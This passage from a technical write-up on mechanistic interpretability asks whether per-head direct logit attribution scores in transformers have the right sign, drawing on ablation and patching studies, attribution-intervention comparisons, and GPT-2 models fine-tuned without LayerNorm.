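| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
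| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Without the head, the model's preference for illegal moves increased, as expected from the head's negative scores. The comparison area makes this much stronger evidence, because a shift shared by all tokens would have affected both areas equally, and so would a change of scale if illegal moves had similar logits in both. The test also includes the response of later layers. But it covers three selected heads and averages over puzzles, so it does not show how often D has the wrong sign.

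The same study may show an effect of the final normalisation. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in the last MLP layer that activate when only one digit can still go in a particular cell. According to its output weights, each neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its own cell by about 3 and has almost no effect on other cells.

They then took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had one possible digit, and set the neurons for one of those cells to their average. The logit of the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.4, perhaps because a score based on weights alone leaves out how strongly the neuron fires. The logit of the correct digit in the other cell rose by 0.66. Only the final normalisation comes after these neurons, so a shorter residual stream could explain the rise. A stream about 4% shorter would be enough if the other logit was near 17, which was the average for the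 model's top predictions in another of their experiments.

Ablating heads in groups gives less information about each head's sign. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* tested the heads that LOCOS selected by replacing each head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, with a fixed average from 50 prompts. The head then attends roughly equally to every position whatever the text, but it still writes an output. In Qwen3-8B, doing this to the top 50 heads cut ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. Doing it to random heads never lowered the score below 0.358. Performance on simple arithmetic and recall of facts from training stayed near normal, so the damage was largely specific to retrieval.

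This is strong evidence that the group matters. But retrieval could collapse even if several of the 50 heads worked against the right answer, since the others might outweigh them. The paper also reports patching heads one at a time in two models. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, only two were in the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B, and only three in Gemma-3-12B. The paper therefore calls its heads "collectively causal" and doesn't claim that each one is causal.

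Some heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B had high LOCOS scores but did not stand out when patched alone. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or parallel heads may compensate when only one of them changes. The paper's experiments could not distinguish these explanations. Patching took roughly a hundred times as much computation as scoring, so it was not done on the paper's other four models.

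*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* ranks the 384 heads of Pythia-410M by the absolute size of their attribution, so the ranking doesn't depend on the sign. It keeps the top 192, narrows these to 48 with single-head interventions, and then uses joint interventions to select a set of at most 12. A head whose score is large but has the wrong sign stays on the list, so an intervention can later correct the sign. However, a head that acts entirely through later layers may be left out, because its score can be close to zero.

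For 500 sampled sets of heads in each of four prompt types, the paper compared the summed attribution with the effect of setting the whole set to zero. The correlations ranged from 0.841 to 0.923, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee the sign for any particular set. The paper also proves bounds that assume a limit on the mismatch between attribution and intervention. If a set's summed attribution exceeds that limit in magnitude, its sign must be right, but finding the limit requires running the interventions.

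*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of signs, though for a score other than D. Its method carries the token direction backwards through the later layers, so the score includes indirect routes to the output that D leaves out. The paper compares this score with exact activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 200 prompts in which the model has to supply a name. The signs agreed for every causally effective head.

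That figure covers only about 120 heads on a single task, because it leaves out the roughly 900 heads with negligible effects. Over all the heads, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.39. The result is mildly reassuring about normalisation, because the method holds the scales fixed and still matched the signs of heads with clear effects. It does not validate the sign of D, because D leaves out the indirect routes.

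Jantsch and colleagues also warn that their method misses suppressive mechanisms, such as negative name mover heads. Perfect agreement is easier to reach if few of the effective heads are negative. Such methods are attractive because they are fast. On questions about longer passages, Jantsch and colleagues' method took about two minutes, compared with about 90 minutes for activation patching.

### Models with LayerNorm removed

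Another option is to study GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, where D equals the exact direct effect. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned all four sizes of GPT-2 to work this way, fixing each LayerNorm divisor at its average at the time of the replacement.

Replacing every divisor at once ruined the model, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and trained the model for some steps after each replacement to let the loss recover. They started with the LayerNorms that feed the MLP layers, then replaced those that feed attention, and replaced the final LayerNorm last. When the divisor is constant, a position with an unusually long residual stream vector can destabilise training, so they added a penalty that encouraged similar lengths at every position.

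The cost in loss was small on text from the Pile, after they had filtered out sequences containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data:

| Model | Training steps | Original loss | Loss without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

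A loss increase of 0.086 means about 9% higher perplexity, and an increase of 0.025 means about 2.5%. Longer training did not close the gap to models fine-tuned with LayerNorm. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, but its median loss was only 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. A very small number of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident seem to have caused the high average.

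An earlier release of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm keeps the LayerNorm code but sets the small constant under the square root to 10¹², which holds the divisor at about a million whatever the input. TransformerLens overwrites that constant when it loads the model, so the user has to set it again. Check 4 with a zero baseline catches a failure to reset it. If the effect of removing a component differs from D, the model is still normalising.

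Even when they load correctly, these models are imperfect substitutes for the originals. Removing LayerNorm made GPT-2 Medium more confident, lowering the average entropy of its predictions from 2.86 to 2.53. The share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. The confidence neurons stopped working, and the first token lost its unusually large norm. Some heads may also have changed what they write.

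A head's D in the altered model is exact for that model, but it is only evidence about the head's effect in the original. If the sign differs between the two models, either the missing normalisation or the extra training could be the cause. Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned control models with LayerNorm, which help to separate these explanations. If the sign in the control matches the sign in the original, the extra training is unlikely to be the cause.

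Attention and the MLP layers remain nonlinear without LayerNorm, so later layers can still reverse a sign, and check 6 is still necessary. Baroni and colleagues worked only with GPT-2. For a recent model, recomputing s in the original is easier and more direct than training a version without normalisation.
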